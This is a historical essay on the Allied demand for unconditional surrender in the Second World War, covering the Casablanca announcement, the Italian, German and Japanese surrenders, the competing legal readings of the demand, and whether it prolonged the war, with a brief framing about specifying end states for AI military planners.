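# Unconditional surrender as a war aim, and what it teaches about absolute termination conditions for AI planners

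## What does "unconditional surrender" mean?

An unconditional surrender is one in which the victor makes no binding promises about how it will treat the defeated side. Besieging armies demanded it of garrisons for centuries, usually under the older name of surrender "at discretion". In the Second World War, a whole coalition adopted it as a war aim. In January 1943, after a conference at Casablanca in Morocco, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill announced that the Allies would accept nothing else from Germany, Italy and Japan. All three surrendered over the next 32 months. In each case the victors then had to work out exactly what the enemy had given up, and they did not always agree.

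### The war from January 1943 to September 1945

- 24 January 1943: Roosevelt and Churchill announce the demand at Casablanca.
- 25 July 1943: Benito Mussolini falls. Italy's new government, under King Victor Emmanuel and Marshal Pietro Badoglio, signs an armistice on 3 September, and the Allies make it public on 8 September.
- 6 June 1944: Allied troops land in Normandy. On 20 July a group of German officers tries to kill Adolf Hitler and fails.
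- 12 April 1945: Roosevelt dies and Harry Truman becomes president. American forces are fighting for Okinawa, which they take in June.
- 30 April 1945: Hitler kills himself. Admiral Karl Dönitz succeeds him.
- 7 and 8 May 1945: The German High Command signs a surrender at Reims and then, because the Soviet Union insists, a second one in Berlin.
- 23 May 1945: The Allies arrest Dönitz's government. On 5 June four Allied powers take supreme authority over Germany.
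- 26 July 1945: The United States, Britain and China issue the Potsdam Declaration, the Allied statement of terms to Japan.
- 6 August 1945: An American atomic bomb destroys Hiroshima. A second hits Nagasaki on 9 August, the day on which the Soviet Union enters the war against Japan, as it had declared in a statement that the Department of State later printed.
- 10 August 1945: Japan offers to accept the Potsdam terms if the emperor keeps his prerogatives. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, answers on 11 August in what historians call the Byrnes note.
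- 14 August 1945: Japan accepts. Its representatives sign the surrender on 2 September.

### Armistice, capitulation, surrender, treaty

An armistice is an agreement to suspend fighting, and it may do little else. Each side keeps its army, and unless they have fixed a term, either may resume fighting after giving notice. A general armistice often includes political clauses, for example on the evacuation of territory, but the state of war continues. It can leave open who has won and what the loser will owe.

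A capitulation is narrower, an agreement by one commander to surrender a body of troops, a fortress or a district to another. His authority covers only his own command, so he cannot cede territory permanently or agree to political terms unless his government has authorised him. The surrendering side's government and the rest of its army stay in the war.

When a government surrenders, it commits the whole state, but the surrender does not determine what the victor will do with the state afterwards. Such a surrender also requires a government that can sign and that its own soldiers will obey, which was a practical worry in 1945.

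A peace treaty legally ends the war and deals with issues such as borders and reparations. It can come long after the surrender. Japan signed its main peace treaty in 1951, six years after it surrendered, and the final settlement for Germany came in 1990.

The American Civil War made the phrase "unconditional surrender" famous, and it shows that such a surrender may cover only part of an enemy's forces. In February 1862 the Confederate general Simon Bolivar Buckner, who commanded Fort Donelson in Tennessee, asked the Union general Ulysses S. Grant for terms. Grant replied that "no terms except an unconditional and immediate surrender can be accepted" and that he proposed to attack at once. Buckner surrendered, and Northern newspapers said that Grant's initials, U. S., stood for Unconditional Surrender. The surrender covered only the fort's garrison, and the Confederacy fought on for three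 more years.

Grant accepted later surrenders on softer terms. At Appomattox in April 1865, he let Robert E. Lee's men go home on parole (on their word that they would not fight again) and keep their side arms and private horses. So the general known for demanding unconditional surrender gave terms to the Confederacy's most famous army. Those terms covered the treatment of soldiers and did not promise that the Confederacy would survive as a state. Grant could be generous about horses because none of the Union's war aims depended on them.

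### Three readings of the phrase

In the Second World War, "unconditional surrender" covered at least three different demands, and an enemy could meet one without meeting another. On the military reading, the enemy's armed forces lay down their arms without terms. On the authority reading, the victor takes supreme authority over the enemy state. On the no-bargaining reading, the victor refuses to negotiate before the surrender, whatever it does afterward.

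Italy surrendered first, and it kept its government even though the surrender was unconditional. Churchill told the House of Commons in February 1944 that Britain had signed the Italian armistice "on the basis of unconditional surrender" with the king and Badoglio (Hansard, 1944). He added that they were still the legitimate government of Italy and that the Allies were working through them.

Germany's armed forces surrendered first, and the Allies declared the surrender of Germany as a whole a month later. General Alfred Jodl signed at Reims for the High Command of the armed forces. Under one clause of DocsTeach's *Act of Military Surrender by Germany* (1945), a later "general instrument of surrender" for Germany as a whole would supersede this act. The Berlin act of 8 May, in the copy held by the European archive CVCE, has the same clause. No German government ever signed a general instrument.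 On 5 June the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France assumed all the powers of the German government, including those of the municipalities. In CVCE's *Allied Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany (5 June 1945)* (1945), they cite the surrender of the German forces and conclude in the next sentence that the surrender of Germany "has thereby been effected". The Allies had arrested the last German government thirteen days earlier, and they gave as a second ground that Germany had no central government capable of taking responsibility.

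Strictly, the victors did not need a signed surrender. An American occupation directive for Germany, reproduced by the online library ibiblio, bases military government on "the unconditional surrender or total defeat of Germany", so conquest alone would have been enough. Washington had also drafted proclamations in case Japan never surrendered.

Japan is the hard case, because American officials read the same text in opposite ways within six weeks. The Potsdam Declaration, in the copy at ibiblio, calls on the Japanese government to proclaim the "unconditional surrender of all Japanese armed forces". That is the military reading, addressed to a government which, by implication, would still be there the next day. The State Department's own Far Eastern staff noticed at once. The Department of State's *Comparison of the Proclamation of July 26, 1945*, which senior officials considered on 30 July,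 set the declaration beside the department's existing policy and found that they did not match:

| Question | Potsdam Declaration, as the staff read it | Department policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who surrenders? | The armed forces | Japan, including the emperor, government and people |
| Is there a contract? | Yes, if Japan accepts the terms | No, the surrender is unilateral |
| Who carries out the terms? | To some extent, Japan in good faith | Allied forces, with no reliance on Japanese good faith |
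| Who governs? | Uncertain, apparently a Japanese government | The Allies, with full powers |

The point about contract was the most awkward because, the staff wrote, international law interprets an ambiguous term in an agreement in favour of the state that accepted it over the state that proposed it. The declaration had many ambiguous terms, which would therefore be read in Japan's favour if Japan accepted. The staff qualified their reading by noting that several Allied aims, such as disarming industry and establishing free speech, could hardly be achieved without direct Allied control of the whole country. They concluded that Japanese acceptance would force changes in several of the department's policies and might lead to later controversy.

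Lawyers elsewhere in Washington tried to restore the authority reading. The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Legal Implications of Unconditional Surrender*, a report for the three departments that ran American policy toward the enemy states, accepted that Potsdam had put the surrender "on the military level", and the lawyers struck out the passages in which the emperor himself surrendered. They also admitted that the German precedent did not fit, because the Allies had taken power in Germany on the ground that no German government existed, and Japan plainly had one. They still expected the victors to have the same legal rights in Japan as in Germany. So they drafted a proclamation that the victors had the legal right to take any steps they thought fit, up to ending Japan's existence as an independent state, which asserted the conclusion more than it argued for it.

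The controversy that State Department staff had predicted arose within days of the signing. General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied supreme commander in Japan, expected the Japanese to dispute that Potsdam obliged them to hand over their archives and diplomatic property. Acheson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman*, recommended fully settling the question of MacArthur's authority, and Truman approved a message to MacArthur on 6 September. Under that message (Truman Library, 1945), relations with Japan "do not rest on a contractual basis, but on an unconditional surrender". The United States would carry out the Potsdam terms in full as a policy it had stated in good faith, not as an obligation to Japan. MacArthur was to rule through the Japanese government as far as that worked, and to entertain no Japanese questions about the scope of his authority.

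The difference between a promise and a policy may have mattered little to Japanese civilians as long as the Americans kept to the policy, but it mattered when the two sides disagreed. A party to a contract can point to what was agreed and argue about what it means, while someone subject to a policy can only make requests. By the definition at the head of this section, Japan surrendered on terms under the July view but unconditionally under the September view, which prevailed because the Americans were in Tokyo by then.

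The no-bargaining reading is the loosest of the three. In October 1944 an MP, Sir T. Moore, asked Churchill whether unconditional surrender was still the policy, given that former enemies had changed sides and were now apparently allies. Churchill replied that it was, "in the sense of 'No bargaining with the enemy'" (Hansard, *unconditional surrender policy*). On this reading the victor may have definite terms in mind and may even publish them. The Allies published their terms for Japan but declined to do so for Germany. Churchill (2019), in an extract from his war memoirs, recalled that the draft conditions for Germany "looked so terrible when set forth on paper" that the drafters withdrew them. The contents list of a US Senate collection at ibiblio shows that notes went back and forth with Japan between 10 and 14 August 1945, which is at least uncomfortably close to bargaining.

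### What the victor still owes

None of the readings allows the victor to do as he likes with the people who have surrendered. The phrase releases him from contractual promises, but the laws of war bind him whether or not he has promised the enemy anything.

Churchill gave the best-known statement of the distinction in the speech of February 1944. According to Hansard, he said unconditional surrender means that the victors "have a free hand", but does not entitle them "to behave in a barbarous manner". He said any obligation on the Allies came from conscience and not from a bargain. In May 1944, as Time reported, he said more briefly that such a surrender gives the enemy no rights but "relieves us from no duty".

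The context of the 1944 passage shows that the Allies wanted a free hand to change Germany's borders. Churchill defined unconditional surrender immediately after telling the House that he and Joseph Stalin agreed on compensating Poland with German land in the north and west. He said Germany had no right under the Atlantic Charter, the 1941 Anglo-American statement of war aims, to block changes to its territory. He also said the Allies would not again listen to the argument Germans had used after 1918, that they had laid down their arms relying on President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points. An Allied promise on territory would have made it harder to give Poland the German land.

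The law protects a side that has handed over its weapons more firmly than the victor's conscience does. The rules annexed to the Hague Convention of 1907 forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered at discretion, that is, unconditionally. The convention's preamble adds that unforeseen cases should not be left "to the arbitrary judgment of military commanders" merely because no written undertaking covers them (National Security Archive, 1907).

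American officials did want to escape the legal limits on an occupier. Department of State staff noted in July 1945 that an ordinary occupying army may keep order, protect its own troops and put pressure on the enemy government, but must work within the country's existing laws and may not rewrite its constitution. The department expected unconditional surrender to remove that limit by giving the Allies every power of the Japanese government. A State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee report records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also asked whether the surrender papers could free the occupying commander from restrictions in international conventions. So Churchill's formula holds for the treatment of prisoners and civilians, but the Americans were also claiming the power to remake a country, which goes well beyond freedom from a bargain.

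### Some terms

A termination condition is the situation in which a belligerent will stop fighting. Every belligerent has one, though governments often keep it vague and usually lower it as losses mount. An absolute termination condition is one that the belligerent will not lower or replace, however great its losses.

Surrender is unconditional if the loser gets no binding promises, whereas a demand is absolute if the side making it would never accept anything else. A government could publicly demand unconditional surrender but be ready to drop the demand after another bad winter. It could also insist absolutely on something small, such as the return of a single island, and make generous promises about everything else. Relaxation is any step by which a side drops, narrows, reinterprets or partly waives a demand, openly or not.

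A settlement ends fighting on terms that bind both sides. Appomattox was a small-scale example. Sometimes two sides can't reach a settlement that would benefit both because one can't be trusted to keep it, which is called a commitment problem. A government that believes its enemy will sign, rearm and attack again has a reason to keep fighting for a result that doesn't depend on the enemy keeping its promises. Political scientists have built formal models of war around that choice.

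An AI planner is an AI system that proposes or chooses military courses of action toward an end state that people have set. Roosevelt and Churchill could announce "unconditional surrender" in 1943 and decide later what it meant. Anyone who gives an AI planner the same aim has to say which reading they intend, because the war with Germany ended in the first week of May 1945 on the military reading and four weeks later on the authority reading.

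## Why did Roosevelt and Churchill make the demand, and how was it first applied?

Roosevelt announced the demand for unconditional surrender to reporters near Casablanca on 24 January 1943, linking it to a story about General Grant. American officials had been discussing the demand for eight months, and Churchill had proposed six days earlier that they state it publicly. Roosevelt nevertheless claimed later that the phrase had come to him as he spoke.

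### From a subcommittee to a press conference

In early 1942 the State Department set up an advisory committee on postwar policy, with a subcommittee on security under the diplomat Norman Davis. In May the subcommittee favored unconditional surrender over an armistice for the main enemy states, with a possible exception for Italy, and Davis told Roosevelt. Sparrow, who directed the Roosevelt library, wrote an essay for it, *The Casablanca Conference*, that traces the idea to American military leaders in the same month. The subcommittee included military officers, so both accounts may describe the same discussion.

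On 7 January 1943, two days before he left for Morocco, Roosevelt met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. He told them, without asking for their advice, that he would talk to Churchill about assuring Stalin that the Allies would go on to Berlin and that their only terms would be unconditional surrender.

At Casablanca, Churchill proposed putting the phrase in a public statement. On the afternoon of 18 January the two leaders met the military chiefs of both countries, and late in the meeting Roosevelt brought up press releases. Churchill suggested announcing that the Allies would fight "to the bitter end" until Germany and Japan had surrendered unconditionally, but he wanted to consult London first. He did not mention Italy. The official minutes, in the copy posted as *Casablanca Conference*, record no comment on the proposal from the military chiefs. The next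 speaker, Field Marshal Sir John Dill, asked for news of General Charles de Gaulle, the Free French leader.

Churchill cabled the War Cabinet on 20 January that leaving Italy out of the demand might encourage a collapse there. The ministers replied the next day that they wanted Italy included. They worried that an exemption would cause misgivings in Turkey and the Balkans, and they thought the prospect of rough treatment would do more to break Italian morale. Churchill later printed both telegrams in his memoirs.

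The U.S. State Department's *Draft Statement to the Press* reproduces a surviving typed draft with handwritten corrections by both leaders. The typed text called for unconditional surrender "by Germany and Japan", and Churchill wrote in "Italy" after "Germany". The department's editors have no doubt he did this after reading the War Cabinet's reply. He also added "and subjugation" to a line about philosophies based on conquest.

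The leaders had planned to meet the press at noon on 22 January. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, persuaded the reluctant president to wait because the two leaders had not agreed on the exact statement. Hopkins noted what was still open: whether to say that Stalin had been invited, what to say about the Southwest Pacific, and whether de Gaulle would reach an arrangement with his rival, General Henri Giraud. He did not list the surrender demand.

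Two days later Roosevelt told the reporters that peace could come only through "the total elimination of German and Japanese war power". He recalled that people used to call Grant "Unconditional Surrender" Grant. According to the U.S. State Department's *Transcript of Press Conference*, he then said that eliminating the war power of Germany, Italy and Japan meant their unconditional surrender. Churchill agreed with everything Roosevelt had said, and closed by demanding the unconditional surrender of "the criminal forces who plunged the world into storm and ruin", a phrase that a hopeful German could have taken to mean only the Nazis. The public learned of the demand from the reporters' stories, because it was not in the formal communiqué, which was released in Washington on 26 January according to the U.S. State Department's *Hopkins Papers* (1943).

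### Did the phrase simply come to him?

Robert Sherwood, Hopkins's biographer, published Roosevelt's version in 1948. Roosevelt said that getting de Gaulle and Giraud to meet had been so hard that it reminded him of bringing Grant and Lee together. He said the press conference then began before there was time to prepare, and Grant's nickname, "Old Unconditional Surrender," came to mind.

Roosevelt can't have improvised the demand at his press conference on 24 January. The U.S. State Department's *President Roosevelt's Press Conference Notes* contain the whole demand, including Italy, and describe it as a "simple formula". A heading in Roosevelt's hand dates their dictation to 22 January, and photographs taken on the 24th show him holding a document, presumably these notes. The notes don't mention Grant, so Roosevelt probably improvised the anecdote about him and later remembered improvising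 the policy.

Churchill also misremembered the events. In July 1949 he told the House of Commons that Roosevelt had made the statement without consulting him, but he corrected himself in November after looking through his papers. Sparrow rejects the story that the statement surprised Churchill, but suggests that the mention of Italy may have startled him, since he had wanted to leave room for a separate peace. Churchill did hold that view on 20 January, but by the 24th he had written "Italy" into the draft himself.

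Elliott Roosevelt, the president's son and an officer at the conference, recalled that his father first used the phrase "unconditional surrender" at lunch with Hopkins and Churchill on 23 January. The editors' note in *Casablanca Conference* places the conversation some days earlier, because Churchill was already using the words on the 18th. The same four men had lunched together that day, less than four hours before Churchill made his proposal. If Elliott only got the date wrong, the president may have raised the phrase privately at that lunch before Churchill raised it in the meeting.

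Roosevelt told the reporters that the demand meant destroying philosophies "based on conquest and the subjugation of other people", not the populations of Germany, Italy or Japan, a distinction that was also in his notes. In a radio address on 12 February he added that the Allies meant no harm to the common people of the Axis nations but would punish their leaders. Neither statement covered borders, occupation or reparations. According to the University of Groningen's *The Politics of War*, Axis propagandists used the demand to argue that the Allies were fighting a war of extermination.

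### Why they wanted it

Reassuring Stalin is the motive with the best evidence from the time. Roosevelt had described the demand to the Joint Chiefs as something to tell Stalin, and his son Elliott recalled that Roosevelt was especially pleased with its likely effect on the Russians. The Soviet Union was fighting most of the German army, and Stalin wanted a landing in France that would draw German divisions away.

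At Casablanca the Allies chose Sicily instead. General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, said on 18 January that a large cross-Channel operation would then be "difficult if not impossible". On 23 January Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Navy, said the Sicily landing needed so many escort ships that the northern supply convoys to Russia would have to stop from about 14 June. Churchill wanted to continue the convoys if losses allowed, but to promise Stalin nothing. He also feared that for perhaps four months in the summer no British or American troops would be fighting the Germans. Roosevelt agreed that this could have a serious effect worldwide.

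So the two leaders had bad news for Stalin, and they could promise to fight to the end without committing any ships. On 25 January they wrote to him that their planned operations, together with his own offensive, "may well bring Germany to her knees in 1943", according to the copy at *America at war! (1941--)*. He may have valued the promise less than they expected. He used the phrase "unconditional surrender" himself in his May Day order of 1943, but in November he told Roosevelt that it was bad tactics toward Germany. *Roosevelt Papers* includes a telegram from the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, which Churchill passed on to the president, reporting that Stalin wanted the Allies to work out terms together and publish them.

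Americans needed some reassurance about Britain as well. Earlier in the meeting of 18 January, Churchill had said that Britain would turn all its resources against Japan once Hitler was beaten. He offered to sign a treaty saying so if it would help with American opinion, but Roosevelt called a formal agreement unnecessary. Churchill then proposed a public statement that neither ally would relax until both Germany and Japan had surrendered, which made much the same pledge.

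The demand also let the Allies postpone their own quarrels. A list of terms for Germany would have forced Washington, London and Moscow to agree on frontiers, which they had already failed to do once. In the spring of 1942 Stalin wanted Britain to recognise his 1941 borders in a treaty of alliance, but after the Americans objected, the treaty left them out. At Casablanca Roosevelt admitted that he had not met all the other Allies, and said only that he had "great confidence" that Russia, China and the rest had the same purposes in mind. A year later he told his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, that he did not like the idea of talks to define "unconditional surrender". No one at Casablanca gave postponement as a reason, so this motive is inferred from Roosevelt's conduct. The inference is strong because Stalin's proposal to draft joint terms would have started the argument that Roosevelt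 kept putting off.

Historians often give the memory of 1918 as the main reason for the demand. Germany signed an armistice that November while its troops were still on foreign soil, and German nationalists later claimed that the army had never been beaten and that politicians at home had betrayed it. General John Pershing, the American commander in France, had urged the Allies to demand unconditional surrender instead. The 1942 subcommittee contrasted surrender with an armistice, which suggests the same concern. Roosevelt gave this reason himself in July 1944, when he told reporters in Hawaii that practically all Germans denied having surrendered in the last war and that this time they would know it.

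But that was eighteen months after Casablanca, and the armistice of 1918 does not appear in the draft, the notes or the transcript. The demand was also an indirect way to counter the legend. Germans could believe their army was unbeaten because they had not seen it beaten at home. Invading and occupying Germany would correct that belief whether or not anyone had signed terms, although an offer of early terms might well have stopped the Allied armies short of the border.

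In Hawaii Roosevelt also told the Grant story again, at length. In his version Lee asks for terms at Appomattox, Grant insists on unconditional surrender, and only after Lee gives in does Grant let the soldiers keep their horses for the spring ploughing. Grant had offered terms at Appomattox, as the previous section described. Roosevelt had combined Fort Donelson and Appomattox, and his version probably shows roughly what he had in mind, which was that the enemy gives up everything first and the victor is generous afterward.

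Of the motives for the demand, the outcry over Admiral François Darlan has the least evidence behind it. Darlan had headed France's Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany, and was in Algiers by chance when the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, left him in charge there in return for a ceasefire. The deal saved lives, but it appalled much of the British and American press, whose writers asked which fascist the Allies would do business with next. Roosevelt called it a temporary expedient. A young Frenchman shot Darlan on Christmas Eve, but the affair still caused anger a month later. On 23 January, de Gaulle told an American general at Casablanca that Darlan had represented the collaborators and that his own people could have nothing to do with him.

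A public promise to bargain with no one was an obvious answer to such critics. According to the University of Groningen account, the phrase was meant to assure people that there would be no separate peace talks with representatives of Fascism and Nazism. Yet the draft, the notes and the transcript don't mention Darlan either, and the case for this motive rests mostly on the timing. The Allies' treatment of Italy that summer suggests that the motive, if it existed, was weak.

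### What the staffs had studied

The US Army's official historian Maurice Matloff found no sign that either the Army or the Joint Staff studied how demanding unconditional surrender would affect the conduct of the war before Roosevelt announced the demand. The officers' silence on 18 January is consistent with this.

The military staffs had studied many other questions. *After TORCH*, a chapter of the Army's official history, describes planners choosing between Sardinia and Sicily and considering ways to bring Turkey into the war, and Roosevelt discussing the next move with the Joint Chiefs in December. The contents list in the Joint Staff's *The Casablanca Conference* includes papers on Axis oil, shipping, Burma and the bombing of Germany, but none on terms of surrender. In a paper of 17 January, the planners assumed that their ultimate objective was to end the war successfully "at the earliest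 practicable date". A day later, Churchill proposed a condition for ending it. Nobody asked the staffs whether the condition was compatible with the objective, though that was a question for them to answer.

The question was also practical, because the Allies were counting on an early Italian collapse. One of Marshall's two reasons for invading Sicily was that it might knock Italy out of the war, which would force Germany to take over Italy's commitments. On 23 January Roosevelt cited reports that Italian morale was deteriorating and wanted the landing brought forward to June, in case the Germans found themselves with "an Italy in revolt". The next day he told the Italians that they could leave the war only by surrendering unconditionally. The War Cabinet had at least considered the effect on Italian morale, though in a telegram sent overnight.

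### Italy: as close as possible

By May 1943 Churchill was offering the Italians some comfort. At a press conference in Washington he advised them to throw themselves on the justice of the countries they had attacked. He also assured them that the Allies did not mean to deprive them of their native soil (The Spectator, *Mr. Churchill Reports Progress*, 1943). Nine months later he insisted that the Allies be free to deal with German territory as they chose.

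On 25 July King Victor Emmanuel dismissed Mussolini, had him arrested, and replaced him with Marshal Pietro Badoglio, who had led Mussolini's conquest of Ethiopia in the 1930s. Badoglio announced that Italy would stay in the war but secretly looked for a way out.

Roosevelt wrote privately to Churchill that they should come "as close as possible" to unconditional surrender and then treat the Italian people well. Within days he made the demand absolute in public, saying on American radio that the terms for Italy were the same as for Germany and Japan, unconditional surrender, and that the Allies would not deal with Fascism. On 30 July he told reporters that he did not mind dealing with a king, a prime minister or the mayor of a village, as long as he was not a member of the Fascist government and could prevent anarchy. Churchill was willing to deal with any non-Fascist authority that could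 deliver what the Allies wanted.

Eisenhower, who was about to invade the mainland, wanted Italy out of the war quickly and had little patience with formulas. On 29 July he broadcast to the Italians, praised them and their royal house for getting rid of Mussolini, and said they could have peace at once on honourable conditions. Two days later Churchill (1943), in *Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt*, agreed that Eisenhower could set eleven paragraphs of conditions if Italy asked for an armistice. These "short terms" were mostly military and required Italy to stop fighting, give up its fleet, return Allied prisoners and open its ports and airfields. Churchill wanted aircraft added to the clause on the fleet, and was content to leave the question of war criminals for later. Neither government was to publish the conditions without the other's approval.

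The British had also drafted a much longer instrument of surrender, with political and economic clauses in formal legal language. Churchill complained in the same telegram that the Americans never mentioned it, although it seemed to him only a fuller version of the short terms. Roosevelt replied that a fixed document might require too much or too little, and that Eisenhower should be left to deal with situations as they arose. That argument is hard to reconcile with a policy whose public appeal was that it could not vary.

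On 4 August a Labour MP, Rhys Davies, asked Eden what honourable conditions Eisenhower had been talking about. Eden replied, "No peace terms have been offered to the Italians", and said the demand was still for unconditional surrender (Hansard, 1943). When Davies pressed him, Eden declined to argue and said he could conceive of an unconditional surrender that was not dishonourable. His answer about peace terms was narrowly true, because the conditions the Allies had settled were for an armistice rather than a peace, and they had not yet handed them to any Italian.

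Badoglio's envoy, General Giuseppe Castellano, left Rome on 12 August and reached Lisbon a few days later to discuss how Italy might change sides. Eisenhower's chief of staff, General Walter Bedell Smith, gave him the short terms on 19 August to accept or refuse. But Smith also had a paper in which Roosevelt and Churchill made a vague promise that the Allies would ease the terms according to how much Italy helped them against Germany.

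Most of the remaining bargaining concerned the Germans. At the end of August Castellano told the Allies that his government could announce an armistice only after they had landed in strength, and he asked for at least fifteen divisions, most of them north of Rome. The Allies had far fewer available and refused to tell him where they would land. He signed the short terms in Sicily on 3 September. A twelfth clause now bound Italy to accept political, economic and financial conditions it would receive later, and Smith handed him the long document once he had signed.

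On 8 September Badoglio tried to delay the announcement. Eisenhower announced anyway that Italy had surrendered its armed forces unconditionally, although the paper Castellano had signed did not contain the word "unconditional". The king and Badoglio fled Rome the next morning and left their army without clear orders. German troops took the capital, disarmed Italian units across the country and the Balkans, and sent several hundred thousand Italian soldiers to camps. Most of the fleet reached Allied ports. Badoglio signed the long terms at Malta on 29 September and objected to the title, "Instrument of Surrender". In November the Allies changed it to "Additional Conditions of the Armistice". They kept the text secret until after the war.

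Forty-five days passed between Mussolini's fall and the announcement of the armistice, and the Germans used them to send division after division over the Alps. The demand for unconditional surrender may have made Badoglio more hesitant, and the argument over long and short terms took up time in London and Washington. But the dates do not support putting most of the blame on the demand, as critics have done for both the delay and much of the slow campaign that followed, in which the Allies did not enter Rome until June 1944. The short terms were ready within a week of Mussolini's fall, and Castellano did not leave Rome until eighteen days after it. Badoglio most wanted protection from the German army, and softer wording would not have given him that. An earlier signature might not have helped the Allies much either, because they needed until 9 September to assemble the ships and troops for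 their main landing at Salerno, south of Naples. Saving ten days in August might still have left fewer Germans around Rome, so the demand probably did some harm, but nobody can say how much.

The king kept his throne, and Badoglio kept his office until the following June. The Allies needed someone whom Italian captains and garrison commanders would obey, and they had kept Darlan for a similar reason. In October Italy declared war on Germany, and the Allies accepted it as a "co-belligerent", a status short of ally. American officials faced a similar choice over the Japanese emperor in 1945.

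### Romania, Bulgaria and Finland

The Casablanca announcement named three enemies, though the University of Groningen account extends the demand to Germany's Balkan satellites. In 1944 the smaller states got written terms, drafted largely in Moscow because the Red Army had reached or crossed their borders. Romania arrested its dictator in August and signed an armistice in September. It lost Bessarabia and northern Bukovina to the Soviet Union, owed $300 million in goods over six years, and had to commit at least twelve infantry divisions against Germany. In return, the Allies said it should get back all or most of Transylvania from Hungary, subject to the peace settlement. Bulgaria signed in October, after a coup and a Soviet occupation, and had to withdraw from the Greek and Yugoslav land it had taken. Finland, with which the United States was never at war, accepted the 1940 border again,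 gave up the Arctic district of Petsamo, and leased the Soviet Union a naval base near Helsinki. It also owed $300 million and had to drive German troops out of Lapland. Its elected government stayed in office, and the Red Army did not occupy the country apart from that base.

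## Did the demand prolong the war against Germany?

Germany fought for more than two years after Casablanca, and for most of the last year many of its generals knew that it could not win. Critics were already saying before the war ended that the demand for unconditional surrender had prolonged it. They had a case, because the phrase was very useful to Nazi propaganda, as British and American staffs told their governments in 1944. But softer terms could have ended the war early only by persuading someone who could make the German army stop fighting, and it is hard to identify such a person.

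### The war that might have ended sooner

The demand prolonged the war only if the war would have ended earlier under some other demand. To show that it would have, a historian must identify a German who would have accepted the other demand, a date, and a reason to think the army would have obeyed him. The best candidates are the conspirators of 20 July 1944. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg was to kill Hitler and use the Home Army, the troops stationed inside Germany, to seize power. General Ludwig Beck, a former chief of the general staff, was to lead the new state. The field marshals on both fronts would have had to take orders from him.

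"Softer terms" could mean keeping the demand but publishing what the Allies planned for Germany, or dropping the demand and bargaining. Nearly all the Allied officers who complained in 1944 wanted the Allies to explain the demand rather than bargain. The British Chiefs of Staff drafted an explanation that February, which Luckhurst prints in *An Unworkable Policy Which Encourages the Enemy to Fight*. Under the draft, Germany would lose its conquests and answer for the damage it had done. The Allies would punish war criminals without mass reprisals, root out the Nazi Party and "Prussian domination and militarism", and then help to build a Germany under the rule of law. A general considering a coup that spring would have learned from the draft that the Allies meant to abolish the German officer corps.

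Softer terms might also have worked without any coup, if soldiers and local commanders had simply given up sooner.

In 1999 the German historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated German military deaths at about 5.3 million, using a sample of the official files on dead and missing servicemen. Roughly half of these deaths came after the beginning of July 1944. By his count, about 350,000 died in August 1944, about 450,000 in January 1945, the worst month of the war, and between 280,000 and 300,000 in each of the next three months. An armistice in autumn 1944 would have saved well over a million German soldiers, as well as Allied soldiers, civilians and prisoners in the camps.

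Fleming condemns the demand in the title of *The Most Ruinous Allied Policy of the Second World War*. In a longer article, now at HistoryNet, he blames it for 418,791 American and 107,000 British and Canadian casualties, the total for the fighting after the Allies took Paris. Those figures are right only if softer terms would have ended the war immediately in August 1944, which he has to prove.

### What Goebbels made of it

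According to HistoryNet, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, told a colleague after the news from Casablanca that he could never have thought up "so rousing a slogan" himself. The quotation is second-hand, but his ministry certainly used the phrase. In January 1944 Britain's Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee reported to the War Cabinet on what Germans were hearing. According to Luckhurst, the message was that Germany would disappear as a nation and that the Allies would hold the whole people responsible for their leaders' crimes, so leaders and people had to stand together.

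The committee concluded that few Germans still expected to win, and that fear of the consequences of defeat was "one of the main influences" keeping them in the war. It thought the lack of any Allied explanation made the fear worse. The committee's assessment is the best contemporary evidence for the critics, since its officers had nothing to gain by criticizing their own government's policy. But they could not poll Germans, and the fear they described had several causes.

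Critics less often quote the paragraph just before that conclusion. In the copy at History Commons, the committee discusses the military men who were likely to start planning a new German war machine once this war was lost. It wrote that an explanation of the phrase would not have much direct effect on them unless it held out some hope that the German military system would survive. Allied policy was to destroy that system. So the committee thought an explanation might reassure civilians and ordinary soldiers, but expected little from the officers, the only one of these groups that could perhaps have ended the war.

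In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, persuaded Roosevelt and Churchill at Quebec to approve a plan to make Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral". The news leaked, giving Goebbels better propaganda material than the vague phrase "unconditional surrender". One Berlin newspaper called the proposal a "satanic plan of annihilation". The US Army's official history, in ibiblio's *Program for Germany*, records that Roosevelt soon told his secretaries of state and war that he had never meant to turn Germany into a wholly agricultural country, but he did not say so publicly. The episode counts against the view that the trouble with "unconditional surrender" was its vagueness, because the Germans were also frightened when they read actual proposals.

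### The opposition and its missing assurances

Anne Armstrong's *Unconditional Surrender* (1961) made the fullest early scholarly case against the demand, relying heavily on what surviving German generals and members of the opposition told her. She concluded that it had discouraged the opposition and made the army more determined to fight. Fleming argues the same, citing individual officers. Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben had been ready to act against Hitler, but said after Casablanca that no honourable man could lead the German people into such a situation. General Heinz Guderian, the tank commander, gave the same reason for refusing to join the conspiracy. Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations who signed the surrender at Reims, told the Nuremberg court that the demand was crucial in keeping him out of it.

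Their testimony is weaker evidence than it looks. Witzleben joined the plot anyway, agreed to command the armed forces after the coup, and was hanged within three weeks of its failure. Guderian accepted the post of army chief of staff the day after the bomb went off and sat on the court that expelled the plotters from the army. Jodl was on trial for his life. After 1945 every German general had a reason to say that he would have turned on Hitler but for the Allies' demand, and Armstrong could not easily correct for that.

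The opposition repeatedly asked for assurances and got none. The journalist Louis Lochner, just back from Berlin, tried to bring Roosevelt a message from it in June 1942, and the White House told him the president had no interest. Helmuth von Moltke, a lawyer in the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, went to Istanbul in 1943. Hans Bernd Gisevius, also of the Abwehr, passed information to Allen Dulles, the American intelligence chief in Bern. Dulles at first thought the demand might have a useful psychological effect. *Unconditional Surrender*, by Agostino von Hassell and Sigrid MacRae, describes how his German contacts argued him out of it. Von Hassell is the grandson of one of the men executed after July 1944, and the book reflects his family's sympathies.

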